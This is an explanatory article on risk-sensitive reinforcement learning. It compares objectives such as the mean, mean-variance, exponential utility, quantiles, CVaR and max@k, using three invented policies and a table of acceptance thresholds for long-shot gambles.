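# Risk-sensitive agents: objectives that depend on the whole distribution of returns

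## Returns, their distributions and the agent that looks only at the average

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts, receives numerical scores for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its scores. Engineers have trained game players, robot controllers and language models this way. Most of this work aims to raise the average score. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning studies agents whose objectives depend on more than the average, so a rare disaster or triumph can change which behaviour is best even when the average stays the same.

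### Rewards, returns and distributions

An agent is the program that makes the decisions. Its policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each available action, in every situation the agent may observe. An episode is one complete run, such as a game of chess, a delivery trip or an attempt at a programming exercise. During the episode the agent collects rewards, which are numbers assigned by a grader, such as a scoreboard, a test suite or another trained model.

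The return is the total reward over the episode. Designers often discount it, which means that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 on the third step adds only 8.1. At γ = 0, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, only the immediate reward matters, and an agent standing some way from a valuable object has no reason to walk towards it. Discounting also keeps the total finite in tasks that never end: a constant reward of R per step adds up to R/(1 − γ).

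The same policy can produce different returns in different episodes. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists the possible sources of this randomness: the rewards, the environment's responses and the policy's choice of actions. The return distribution of a policy is the set of returns it can produce, together with their probabilities. One can picture it as a histogram of the returns from a very large number of episodes, with the policy held fixed.

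The mean of that histogram is the average return, calculated by multiplying each return by its probability and adding the results. A quantile is the return at a given position in the ranking from worst to best. The 5% quantile is the lowest return such that at least 5% of episodes end there or below, and the 50% quantile is the median. The tails are the worst few percent and the best few percent of episodes. A skewed distribution is lopsided, with a long, thin tail on one side.

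### Three policies

Three invented policies make the differences easy to compute.

| Policy | Possible returns | Mean | Median | Standard deviation (typical spread) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10, always | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Long Shot | −1 with probability 0.99; 900 with probability 0.01 | 8.01 | −1 | about 90 |
| Hidden Loss | 12 with probability 0.99; −100 with probability 0.01 | 10.88 | 12 | about 11 |

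Long Shot loses a little in almost every episode, and its return distribution has a long upper tail. Hidden Loss has the opposite skew. It beats Steady in 99 episodes out of 100, and an observer who watched a few dozen episodes would probably see nothing wrong with it.

A risk-neutral agent ranks policies only by their means, so it picks Hidden Loss, with Steady second and Long Shot last. The mean of Hidden Loss is only 0.88 higher than that of Steady, and the two would tie if the bad outcome were −188. The agent doesn't avoid long shots as such, and would rank Long Shot first if its prize were above 1,187.

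### Why the average became the standard

Much of the reason for using the average is mathematical convenience. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so an agent can split the value of a situation into the average reward of the next step plus the (discounted) average value of wherever that step leads. This is the Bellman equation, and it lets an algorithm solve a long problem one step at a time. Other summaries, such as the median, do not split this way. Suppose a step gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, so its median reward is 0. Two independent steps of this kind give a total of 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, so the median of the total is 10, although the medians of the two steps add up to 0. The mean is 4 for each step and 8 for the total. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*,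 observe that most existing theory in the field relies on this additivity of means, explicitly or implicitly.

The average is also easy to estimate. A program needs only a running total and a count, and the estimate is right on average however few episodes it is based on. A single estimate can still be badly wrong. In 100 episodes of Hidden Loss, there is a 37% chance that the loss never occurs, and the estimate is then 12.

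If an agent faces the same gamble many times and the results add up, the average result per episode tends towards the mean, by the law of large numbers. Over 10,000 episodes Steady collects 100,000, while Hidden Loss collects about 108,800, give or take roughly 1,100, and is almost certain to finish ahead. Philosophers apply a version of this argument to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives long-run arguments as one of two types of defence for expected utility theory, under which a person should choose the act with the highest probability-weighted average of utility. The other type derives the rule from axioms about coherent preference. In *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility*, Schwarz (2018) sets out the simple form of the long-run argument, in which the options, outcomes and probabilities are the same each time, and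 objects that it covers only some of the cases it needs to cover.

### Where the case weakens

The law of large numbers does not justify using the average for a decision made only once, though one can still defend the average by appeal to the axioms. A single episode of Hidden Loss returns either 12 or −100, although the average is 10.88. A moderate number of repetitions may not help much either. Over 100 episodes, Hidden Loss finishes behind Steady whenever the loss occurs twice or more, which happens about 26% of the time.

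Irreversible losses cause more trouble because they break the assumption that there will be a next time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) notes that most learning algorithms with formal performance guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, and essentially work by trying everything. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The short route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The short route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the short route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

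The problem comes partly from where the episode ends. If the episode is a planned series of trips, and a wrecked robot earns nothing for the rest of the series, the safe route has the higher average return once the series reaches 23 trips. In this case, redefining the episode fixes the problem, and the agent can stay risk-neutral.

That repair doesn't work for Baumann and colleagues' other example. An agent starts with 100 and may stake any share of its wealth on a fair coin, round after round. Heads adds 50% to the stake and tails removes 40%. Betting everything gains 5% per round on average, so an average-maximiser bets everything. After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but three of the four are below the starting 100. The mean keeps growing by 5% a round while the typical run shrinks by roughly 5% a round, because a vanishing fraction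 of extremely lucky runs accounts for the average. Lengthening the episode makes this worse. Gains and losses multiply here instead of adding, so the long-run argument for the average no longer applies. Baumann and colleagues also report an earlier experiment in which PPO, a widely used training method, learned policies that were less reckless than betting everything but still ended below their initial wealth.

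(Somebody who ran a huge number of independent copies for a few rounds and pooled the proceeds would collect something close to the average. Whether the average is the right target depends on who bears the result.)

The average also suits some tasks poorly because only the best result counts. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on one open problem at a time, such as writing a faster program for a graphics chip. They point out that a policy can have a very low average reward and still succeed if it sets a new record once, and that training for the average can push a policy towards safe actions that never set one. Keeping the better of just two attempts changes the ranking of the three policies, with Long Shot averaging 16.9, Hidden Loss just under 12 and Steady 10.

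Designers can often fix these problems by changing the rewards and still maximising the average. If a loss of −100 is really a catastrophe, they can call it −1,000, and the average-maximiser will choose Steady without any new theory of risk. But changing the rewards doesn't work for every objective. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) treat the average as one of a family of objectives that each score the whole return distribution. They discuss the "reward hypothesis", the textbook claim that maximising the average sum of some reward signal can express every goal, and cite four papers that disprove it for some readings of "goal". They say that redesigned rewards can reproduce some objectives in the family, if the agent can also observe a running record of what it has collected so far, but that no redesign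 can reproduce others, including any objective that is not the average of some function of the return. They add that even where a suitable reward exists, it may not be the simplest way to state the goal.

### Chance and ignorance

An agent can be unsure of its return for two reasons. It may know the exact probabilities but still be unable to predict a random outcome, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, or chance. Or it may not know the probabilities, which they call epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance.

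Suppose an agent has tried Long Shot 50 times and received −1 each time. It doesn't know whether the policy pays 900 once in a hundred episodes or never pays at all, and more episodes will reduce that ignorance. If the agent knew for certain that the chance was 1%, the ignorance would be gone, but the outcome of its next episode would be just as random. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) likewise distinguish parametric uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, from intrinsic uncertainty, which comes from chance. The return distribution describes intrinsic uncertainty, which is also the basis of classic approaches to risk.

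Chance and ignorance are easy to confuse in practice because an agent has only an estimate of its return distribution, and ignorance can distort that estimate. An agent that has run Hidden Loss 100 times without meeting the loss may well have learned a distribution with a single spike at 12 and no lower tail. A narrow learned distribution is therefore weak evidence of safety. One remedy is to train several learners, each of which estimates the full distribution, and compare them. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes this method, which Clements and colleagues formalised in 2020. Disagreement among the learners measures ignorance, and the spread that remains after averaging their distributions measures chance. The measure of ignorance depends on variety among the learners, though, and if all of them trained on the same 100 loss-free episodes, they may all learn the same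 spike.

### Learning a distribution and acting on it

Distributional reinforcement learning methods estimate the whole distribution of returns. For each action in each situation, an ordinary method stores the average return that follows, while a distributional method stores a histogram or a set of quantiles. It learns these through a version of the Bellman equation in which the return from the current situation has the same distribution as the next reward plus the discounted return from the next situation.

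Agents that learn the whole distribution of returns mostly don't use it to manage risk. C51, an early agent of this type, outperformed every previous improvement to DQN, a standard method that learns only averages, on a set of 57 Atari games. But Dabney and colleagues note that C51 and its successors up to then chose their actions entirely by the mean of the learned distribution. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that methods that store quantiles score an action by averaging them, which gives the expected return. *Flow-based Policy With Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Trajectory Optimization* (2026) still defines its best policy as the one with the highest mean.

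Théate and Ernst (2022) say in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the extra work of learning the whole distribution is usually done because a richer picture of the environment improves average performance. A typical distributional agent could therefore learn Hidden Loss perfectly, with one spike at 12 and a small one at −100, compute the average of 10.88, and choose it anyway. Even if we find that a system represents a rare disaster internally, we know little about whether it will avoid one. To get different behaviour, a designer has to replace the final averaging step with some other score.

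That replacement is possible only if the agent still has the information about the distribution. In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) studied agents that plan with a learned model of their environment that gets every average right and nothing more. In their example, one action has a return spread evenly between −2 and 2, but the learned model shows it returning exactly 0 every time. A risk-neutral agent loses nothing by planning with that model. An agent that dislikes spread can't use it to tell this action from the less variable alternative, and may choose the wrong one. Kastner and colleagues prove more generally that such models always yield the best policy only for objectives that rank policies exactly as the mean does.

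## Ways of scoring a whole distribution of outcomes

An agent that has learned return distributions still needs a rule that turns each one into a single number so that it can rank policies. The average is one such rule, and the table compares it with seven others.

| Objective | What the agent scores | Steady | Long Shot | Hidden Loss | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average return | 10 | 8.01 | 10.88 | Hidden Loss |
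| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | The average, less a penalty for spread | 10 | −72.4 | 9.6 | Steady |
| Exponential utility, λ = −0.05 | An average dominated by bad returns | 10 | −0.8 | −14.1 | Steady |
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.01 | An average dominated by good returns | 10 | 441 | 11.3 | Long Shot |
| Median | The middle return | 10 | −1 | 12 | Hidden Loss |
| Lower-tail CVaR, 5% | The average of the worst 5% | 10 | −1 | −10.4 | Steady |
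| Upper-tail CVaR, 5% | The average of the best 5% | 10 | 179.2 | 12 | Long Shot |
| Max@2 | The average of the better of two attempts | 10 | 16.9 | 12.0 | Long Shot |

All eight rules score a guaranteed return as the return itself, so Steady scores 10 under every rule. Each of the other scores is therefore a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that an agent values exactly as much as the gamble. For example, an agent using exponential utility at λ = 0.01 would give up Long Shot for a guaranteed 442 but not for 440. An agent is risk-averse about a gamble if the certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average return, and risk-seeking if it is above.

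Each policy ranks first under at least two of the rules, so we can't predict which policy an agent will choose if we know only that it is "risk-sensitive".

### Mean minus variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the return from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A mean-variance agent maximises

E[R] − c · Var(R)

where E means "the average of", R is the return and c sets the size of the penalty. Kastner and colleagues trace the rule to Harry Markowitz's work of 1952 on investment portfolios. The variances of the three policies are 0, about 8,037 and about 124, so a mean-variance agent switches from Hidden Loss to Steady once c exceeds about 0.007.

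Variance treats deviations above and below the mean alike. By this measure Long Shot is by far the riskiest of the three, even though it never loses more than 1 and about 99% of its variance comes from the prize.

A worse problem is that, at c = 0.01, Long Shot scores −72.4, which is far below anything it can return. An agent with this objective would therefore prefer a policy that always returns −50, although Long Shot beats that policy in every episode. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives a less extreme case. A robot can use either of two controllers, and four disturbances are equally likely. The first controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the disturbance, and the second has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first controller's cost is never higher and is sometimes lower. But a robot that minimizes the mean plus the variance picks the second, because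 its smaller variance brings the total to about 3.44, compared with 3.75 for the first.

One fix is to count only returns below the mean. The lower semideviation is calculated like the standard deviation, but treats every return above the mean as equal to the mean. It is 0 for Steady, 9.0 for Long Shot and 11.1 for Hidden Loss, so Hidden Loss becomes the riskiest policy, which is surely closer to what most people mean by risk.

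### Expected utility

An expected-utility agent first passes each return through a function u, the utility function, and then averages the results:

E[u(R)]

An agent is risk-neutral if its utility function is a straight line, risk-averse if the function is concave (flattening as returns rise), and risk-seeking if the function is convex (steepening as returns rise), as Dabney and colleagues explain. The certainty equivalent is the sure return whose utility equals the average utility.

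Suppose a point lost counts twice as much as a point gained, so that u(x) = x for gains and 2x for losses. The three policies then score 10, 7.02 and 9.88, so Steady ranks first. This has the same effect as changing the −100 to −200 and averaging as before.

An expected-utility score can take the whole distribution into account, but each outcome contributes to it separately. The disaster in Hidden Loss contributes its probability times its utility, whatever else might have happened in that episode. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices satisfy four axioms behaves as though it maximises the average of some utility function. The independence axiom makes the contributions separate, and it is the one that people most often violate.

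### Exponential utility

One utility function has a special place in reinforcement learning. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, write the objective as

U = (1/λ) ln E[exp(λR)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(x) is e raised to the power x. A negative λ makes the agent risk-averse and a positive λ makes it risk-seeking. As λ approaches zero, U approaches the plain average. The logarithm and the division by λ turn the average utility back into a certainty equivalent.

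For Hidden Loss at λ = −0.05, the usual return of 12 becomes exp(−0.6), or about 0.55, and the disaster becomes exp(5), or about 148. Multiplying by their probabilities, 0.99 and 0.01, gives 0.54 and 1.48, so the disaster supplies nearly three quarters of the sum. The sum is 2.03, its logarithm is 0.707, and dividing by −0.05 gives a score of −14.1. A less risk-averse agent would also avoid Hidden Loss, since Steady already ranks first at λ = −0.01.

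The same coefficient makes the agent indifferent to the size of large gains. Long Shot's prize becomes exp(−45), which is effectively zero, so raising the prize from 900 to a million would leave the score at −0.8. At λ = 0.01, the prize instead becomes exp(9), or about 8,100, and outweighs everything else.

Economists call the risk-averse case constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. Adding 1,000 to every return raises every score by exactly 1,000 and leaves the agent's choices the same, but multiplying the returns can change its choices. Doubling the returns of Hidden Loss while keeping λ at −0.05 takes the score from −14.1 to about −108, because the disaster now enters the formula as exp(10) instead of exp(5). The effect of λ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, and a designer who multiplies the rewards by ten has to divide λ by ten to keep the agent's choices the same.

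For a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², the objective has a simple form. The average of exp(λR) is then exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2), and taking the logarithm and dividing by λ leaves

U = μ + λσ²/2

Marthe and colleagues print this formula without the 1/2, which would double the effect of the variance. With a mean of 10, a variance of 4 and λ = −0.5, the correct score is 9, but omitting the 1/2 gives 8.

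The mean-minus-variance formula matches exponential utility for bell curves, but the two can differ greatly for lopsided distributions. At λ = −0.05, the formula gives Long Shot about −193, when its true score is −0.8, and gives Hidden Loss 7.8, when its true score is −14.1. It wrongly ranks Hidden Loss above Long Shot because it treats a rare windfall and a rare disaster alike.

Exponential utility is popular partly for computational reasons. Marthe and colleagues prove that, for episodes of fixed length without discounting, the only objectives an agent can optimise exactly by working one step at a time are exponential utilities and their limiting case, the plain average.

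### Quantiles and thresholds

An agent can also rank policies by a single quantile, such as the median or the 5% quantile. Banks call the loss at a low quantile the value at risk.

A quantile marks a point in the ranking of outcomes and doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. The median of Hidden Loss is 12, and it would still be 12 if the disaster's return were −1 billion. Moving to a more cautious quantile doesn't necessarily help, as the 5% and 2% quantiles are also 12. The disaster appears only at the 1% quantile, which is −100. Quantiles can also miss a rare gain, as in Long Shot, where every quantile up to the 99% one is −1.

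Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the danger of using value at risk with two policies. The first has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. A robot that minimises value at risk at the 30% level compares 2 with 1.99 and chooses the second policy, accepting a 20% chance of a ten-billion cost to reduce its value at risk by 0.01.

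A close relative is the probability of reaching a target. The choice then depends heavily on where the target is:

- For a return of at least 0, the probabilities are 100%, 1% and 99%, and Steady wins.
- For at least 11, they are 0%, 1% and 99%, and Hidden Loss wins.
- For at least 100, only Long Shot has any chance at all.

The probability that the return reaches a target is a form of expected utility, with a utility of 1 at or above the target and 0 below it. Engineers use the same idea in chance constraints, which limit the probability of a bad event. Majumdar and Pavone consider these constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for cases where the size of the loss varies.

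### Averages over a tail

Lower-tail conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst given fraction of outcomes. Many financial writers call it expected shortfall. If q(u) is the u-quantile of the return, then at level α

CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

which is the average of all the quantiles from 0 up to α.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain the definition of expected shortfall using a large sample. We sort the returns from worst to best and average the lowest 5%. In 10,000 episodes of Hidden Loss, we expect about 100 disasters. If there are exactly 100, the worst 500 episodes have 100 returns of −100 and 400 returns of 12, which average −10.4.

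They also warn against a common shortcut, which is to average every return at or below the 5% quantile. The shortcut gives the correct value for a smooth distribution. But in Hidden Loss, the 5% quantile is 12 and no return exceeds 12, so the shortcut averages all 10,000 episodes and gives the plain mean, 10.88. Their general formula corrects this by subtracting the contribution of returns ranked above the lowest 5%. Implementers need this formula when rewards take only a few values, such as pass or fail.

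When the level α is 100%, CVaR equals the mean return, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible return. Hidden Loss scores 12 − 1.12/α at any level of 1% or more, so a CVaR agent prefers Steady to Hidden Loss at every level below 56%. At 5% it also prefers Long Shot to Hidden Loss, the opposite of their ranking by variance.

Lower-tail CVaR ignores everything outside the tail, so two policies with the same worst 5% tie at the 5% level even if one is far better in the remaining 95%. Long Shot, for example, scores −1 at that level whether the prize is 900 or nine million. A designer who cares about both the tail and the rest of the distribution can add the mean to the objective. For example, half the mean plus half the 5% CVaR gives scores of 10, 3.5 and 0.2.

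Upper-tail CVaR averages the best fraction of returns rather than the worst. At 5%, one fifth of Long Shot's tail is episodes that win 900 and the rest return −1, so it scores 179.2. Hidden Loss scores 12, and its disaster doesn't affect the score because it falls outside the best 5%.

### Reweighting by rank, and the best of several attempts

CVaR belongs to a larger family. Line up all possible outcomes from worst to best. The ordinary mean gives the worst tenth of the line a tenth of the weight, the next tenth another tenth, and so on. A distortion changes these weights according to rank, and then takes the average as usual:

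score = ∫₀¹ q(u) dβ(u)

Here β(u) is the share of the total weight on the worst fraction u of outcomes. If β(u) = u, the score is the mean. If β rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the worst 5% and then stays at 1, the score is the 5% lower-tail CVaR.

Max@k, the expected best score among k independent attempts, is also a distortion, with β(u) = uᵏ. The best of k attempts falls in the worst fraction u of the distribution only if all k attempts do, which happens with probability uᵏ. At k = 2, the worst half of the distribution gets only a quarter of the weight.

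Two attempts at Long Shot both miss the prize with probability 0.9801, so its score at k = 2 is 0.0199 × 900 − 0.9801, or about 16.9. Long Shot scores about 85 with 10 attempts and about 570 with 100, while Hidden Loss can never score above 12. An agent that works this way appears to gamble in any single episode, even though its rewards include no preference for risk.

Max@k almost ignores failures. Two attempts at Hidden Loss both end in disaster only once in 10,000 times, so even if the disaster had a return of −10,000, Hidden Loss would score 11.0 and still rank ahead of Steady. Ignoring failures is fine when they can be thrown away, as with failed attempts at a proof, but not when a robot crashes, because the owner has to pay for the crash even if another attempt succeeds.

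When a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, max@k becomes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that is right 1% of the time has a pass@100 of about 63%. Developers have also begun to train language models to maximize such scores.

Using the average of the worst of k attempts instead gives a cautious objective. With k = 2 it gives 10, −0.9 and 9.8, so it selects Steady, whereas the average of the better of two attempts selects Long Shot and the average of a single attempt selects Hidden Loss.

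### Bending the outcomes or bending the probabilities

Expected utility changes only how much each outcome is worth, while a distortion changes only the probabilities. Either can produce caution or boldness, but they don't produce the same choices, even though Dabney and colleagues call them "fundamentally equivalent". A pair of questions that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 shows the difference.

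| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second, a combination that no utility function allows. If the utility of nothing is zero, and u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, then choosing A first means that u(1) is greater than 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), so 0.11u(1) is greater than 0.10u(5). Choosing B second means that 0.10u(5) is greater than 0.11u(1), which contradicts this. An expected-utility agent may be cautious enough to choose A twice, if the first million is worth more than 40 times as much to it as each of the next four, or it may choose B twice.

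The conflict comes from the independence axiom, which requires that changing a part common to both options never reverses a preference. In the first choice, both options contain an 89% chance of $1 million. Replacing that shared part with an 89% chance of nothing turns the first choice into the second. People who reverse their preference seem to care about the whole gamble, giving more weight to a 1% chance of nothing when the alternative is certain than when they will probably get nothing anyway.

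A distortion can reproduce the usual pattern. EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, a page in an online economics handbook, scores a gamble by applying a function f to the chance of receiving more than each amount, then adding up the results over all amounts. Suppose f cubes the chance, which amounts to judging a gamble by the worst of three draws. In the first choice, A scores 1 (in millions). B offers a 99% chance of at least one million, which shrinks to 0.970, and a 10% chance of four million more, which shrinks to 0.001 × 4. B's total is 0.974, so A scores higher. In the second choice, A scores 0.11³, or about 0.0013, and B scores 0.001 × 5, or 0.005, so B scores higher.

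This agent violates independence but obeys a substitute for it. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) proposes that independence should hold for mixtures of payments instead of mixtures of probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers gamble X to gamble Y. Under Yaari's axiom, it must also prefer a gamble that pays half of X plus half of a third gamble Z to one that pays half of Y plus half of Z. In each mixture, the outcomes of the two gambles are matched by rank, best with best and so on down to worst with worst.

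Expected-utility agents break that rule, often for good reasons. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its return. A coin flip for 0 or 100 has an average utility of 5, the same as a sure 25, so the agent prefers a sure 30 to the flip. Now average each option's payoffs with a sure 1,000. The agent must choose between a sure 515 and a coin flip for 500 or 550. It takes the flip, which is worth about 525 to it. Most people would find that reasonable, because an agent guaranteed at least 500 can afford a small gamble. A distortion agent that prefers the sure 30 in the first choice must also prefer the sure 515 in the second.

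Both theories have anomalies, and EconPort describes those of Yaari's theory as the exact reverse of those in expected utility. An agent that satisfies both forms of independence, along with the other axioms, has to be risk-neutral. One can tell the two kinds of agent apart by keeping the outcomes fixed and varying only the probabilities. An expected-utility agent's score changes linearly with the probabilities, while a distortion agent's score generally doesn't.

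### Lottery tickets and insurance

Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. These usually lose money on average, but a ticket adds risk and a policy removes it, so neither a general liking for risk nor a general dislike of it explains why people buy both.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained two common preferences by proposing that people overweight small probabilities. People typically prefer a 0.1% chance of winning $5,000 to a sure $5, and they also prefer paying $5 to facing a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000. The two options in each choice have the same average outcome. But someone who treats 0.1% as though it were 1% values the chance of winning at $50 and treats the risk of losing as a $50 loss, so giving up $5 seems worthwhile in both cases.

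The three example policies show the same thing. Suppose an agent gives 5% of the weight to the best 1% of outcomes and 5% to the worst 1%, and spreads the remaining 90% evenly over the middle. Long Shot then scores about 44, Steady 10 and Hidden Loss 6.4. The agent chooses Long Shot over Steady, which is like buying a lottery ticket. Offered only Steady and Hidden Loss, it chooses Steady and gives up 0.88 of average return to avoid the disaster, which is like buying insurance. Someone who saw only one of these choices would badly misjudge the agent's attitude to the other.

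A utility function that exaggerates very large gains and losses could lead to the same choices as overweighting small probabilities when those outcomes are unlikely. But it would exaggerate them at every probability, while an agent that overweights small probabilities stops doing so when the same prize becomes likely.

In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people overweight small probabilities. They also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they give losses more weight than gains of the same size. The theory describes how people choose and was not meant as advice.

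The first version, from 1979, distorted the probability of each outcome separately, which can give a worse policy a higher score. Suppose a person treats 1% as 5% and 0.1% as 1%, and we replace Long Shot's single prize of 900 with ten slightly different prizes just below 900, each with a chance of 0.1%. The new policy is strictly worse, but the total weight on its prizes rises from 5% to 10%, so its score goes up. Later theories, including Kahneman and Tversky's own version of 1992, avoid this by assigning weights according to the rank of each outcome. The ten prizes then share the weight that the single prize had.

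### Which scores are coherent

Given so many possible objectives, it's natural to ask which of them are sensible. In the late 1990s a group of financial mathematicians, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, proposed four requirements and called any measure that satisfied all of them coherent. Majumdar and Pavone argue for the same requirements in robotics. They imagine an agency that demands a cash deposit from a robot's owner to cover whatever damage the robot may do, and ask how the deposit ought to behave. In terms of returns, where a higher score is better, the four requirements are:

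- **Monotonicity.** If one policy returns at least as much as another in every circumstance, it scores at least as high.
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a sure 5 to the return adds exactly 5 to the score.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every return doubles the score.
- **Superadditivity.** Two policies run together, with their returns added up, score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores.

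The last one gives credit for diversification, since one robot may do well when the other does badly. (For costs, where lower is better, the inequality runs the other way and the name is subadditivity.)

| Objective | Monotonicity | Translation | Homogeneity | Superadditivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean minus variance | no | yes | no | no |
| Exponential utility | yes | yes | no | no |
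| Quantile | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Lower-tail CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Upper-tail CVaR, max@k | yes | yes | yes | no |

Majumdar and Pavone also say that mean-variance fails translation invariance. This looks like a slip, because adding a constant to every return raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

Two copies of Hidden Loss show how quantiles fail. At the 1.5% level, each copy has a quantile of 12, so their separate scores add up to 24. If the two run together independently, the chance that at least one hits the disaster is 1.99%, which is more than 1.5%, so the quantile of their total drops to −88. A regulator who approved each robot on its own quantile would have approved a pair that fails the same test. With lower-tail CVaR at that level, the separate scores add up to about −125 and the pair scores about −89, so diversification improves the score.

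Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call an incoherent measure a measure of risk, and compare using one to reading the temperature off a barometer. Regulators eventually moved toward coherent measures too. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

Majumdar and Pavone add two further requirements: the score should depend only on the return distribution, and it should give no credit for combining policies whose returns always rise and fall together. The measures that meet all six requirements are exactly the weighted mixtures of lower-tail CVaRs at different levels. Equivalently, they are the distortions that never give a better-ranked outcome more weight than a worse-ranked one. Every coherent measure also equals the worst average over some set of alternative probabilities,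 which is why people sometimes use CVaR to protect against a wrong model.

I would not treat coherence as compulsory, though, and its own advocates have some doubts.

Majumdar and Pavone note that superadditivity is hard to interpret in low-level control. If a humanoid robot has one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target, it can't perform the two tasks separately, so there is nothing to diversify. Homogeneity is also questionable when large losses are disproportionately bad. If a loss of 150 would bankrupt the owner, a loss of 200 is more than twice as bad as a loss of 100. Exponential utility can reflect this, but CVaR can't.

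Superadditivity also rules out every risk-seeking objective in the table. Two independent Long Shots each have an upper 1% CVaR of 900, so superadditivity requires their sum to score at least 1,800. It scores only about 908, because both prizes almost never occur in the same episode. An objective that penalises diversification is plainly bad for a bank. The penalty matters much less to a laboratory that wants a single record-breaking result and can discard its failures, because the laboratory never adds the returns together.

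## When an agent accepts frequent small losses for a rare large gain

Long Shot has the same payoff structure as many real gambles, such as lottery tickets and exploratory oil wells. The agent can bet, losing c with probability 1 − p and winning G with probability p, or do nothing and get 0. Each objective has a threshold, the smallest p at which the agent accepts the bet.

### The smallest acceptable chance of winning

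Suppose a gamble wins G with probability p and otherwise loses c. A risk-neutral agent accepts it if the expected gain, pG − (1 − p)c, is above zero, which means p > c/(G + c). With a loss of 1 and a prize of 900, the probability of winning must be greater than 1/901.

Upper-tail CVaR at level a counts only the best fraction a of episodes. If p is below a, that fraction contains every win, and losses fill the rest. The score is

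(pG − (a − p)c)/a

which is positive when p > a · c/(G + c). The threshold is therefore a times the risk-neutral one.

If each attempt gains G with probability p and otherwise loses c, a risk-neutral agent accepts the gamble when p exceeds c/(G + c). An agent that counts only the best of k attempts loses c only if every attempt fails, so it accepts when its chance of at least one win, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, exceeds the same threshold. For small p that chance is roughly kp, so the agent accepts when p is only about 1/k of what a risk-neutral agent requires.

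With exponential utility, the agent compares the average of exp(λR) with exp(0), which is 1. It accepts when

p > (1 − exp(−λc)) / (exp(λG) − exp(−λc))

and the formula holds for negative λ as well.

| Agent | Smallest acceptable p (c = 1, G = 900) | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 1 in 814,000 |
| Best of 100 attempts | 0.000011 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Upper-tail CVaR, 5% | 0.000055 | 1 in 18,000 |
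| Best of 2 attempts | 0.00056 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.0011 | 1 in 901 |
| Exponential utility, λ = −0.01 | 0.00995 | about 1 in 100 |
| Exponential utility, λ = −0.05 | 0.049 | about 1 in 20 |
| Lower-tail CVaR, 5% | 0.95 | 19 in 20 |

The last agent is so strict because its worst 5% of episodes are all losses unless the bet wins more than 95% of the time. The size of the prize therefore has almost no effect on its decision.

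Doubling the prize to 1,800 roughly halves the threshold for a risk-neutral agent but divides it by about 8,100 for an agent with λ = 0.01. For an agent with λ = −0.05, the threshold stays at about 4.9% however large the prize is.

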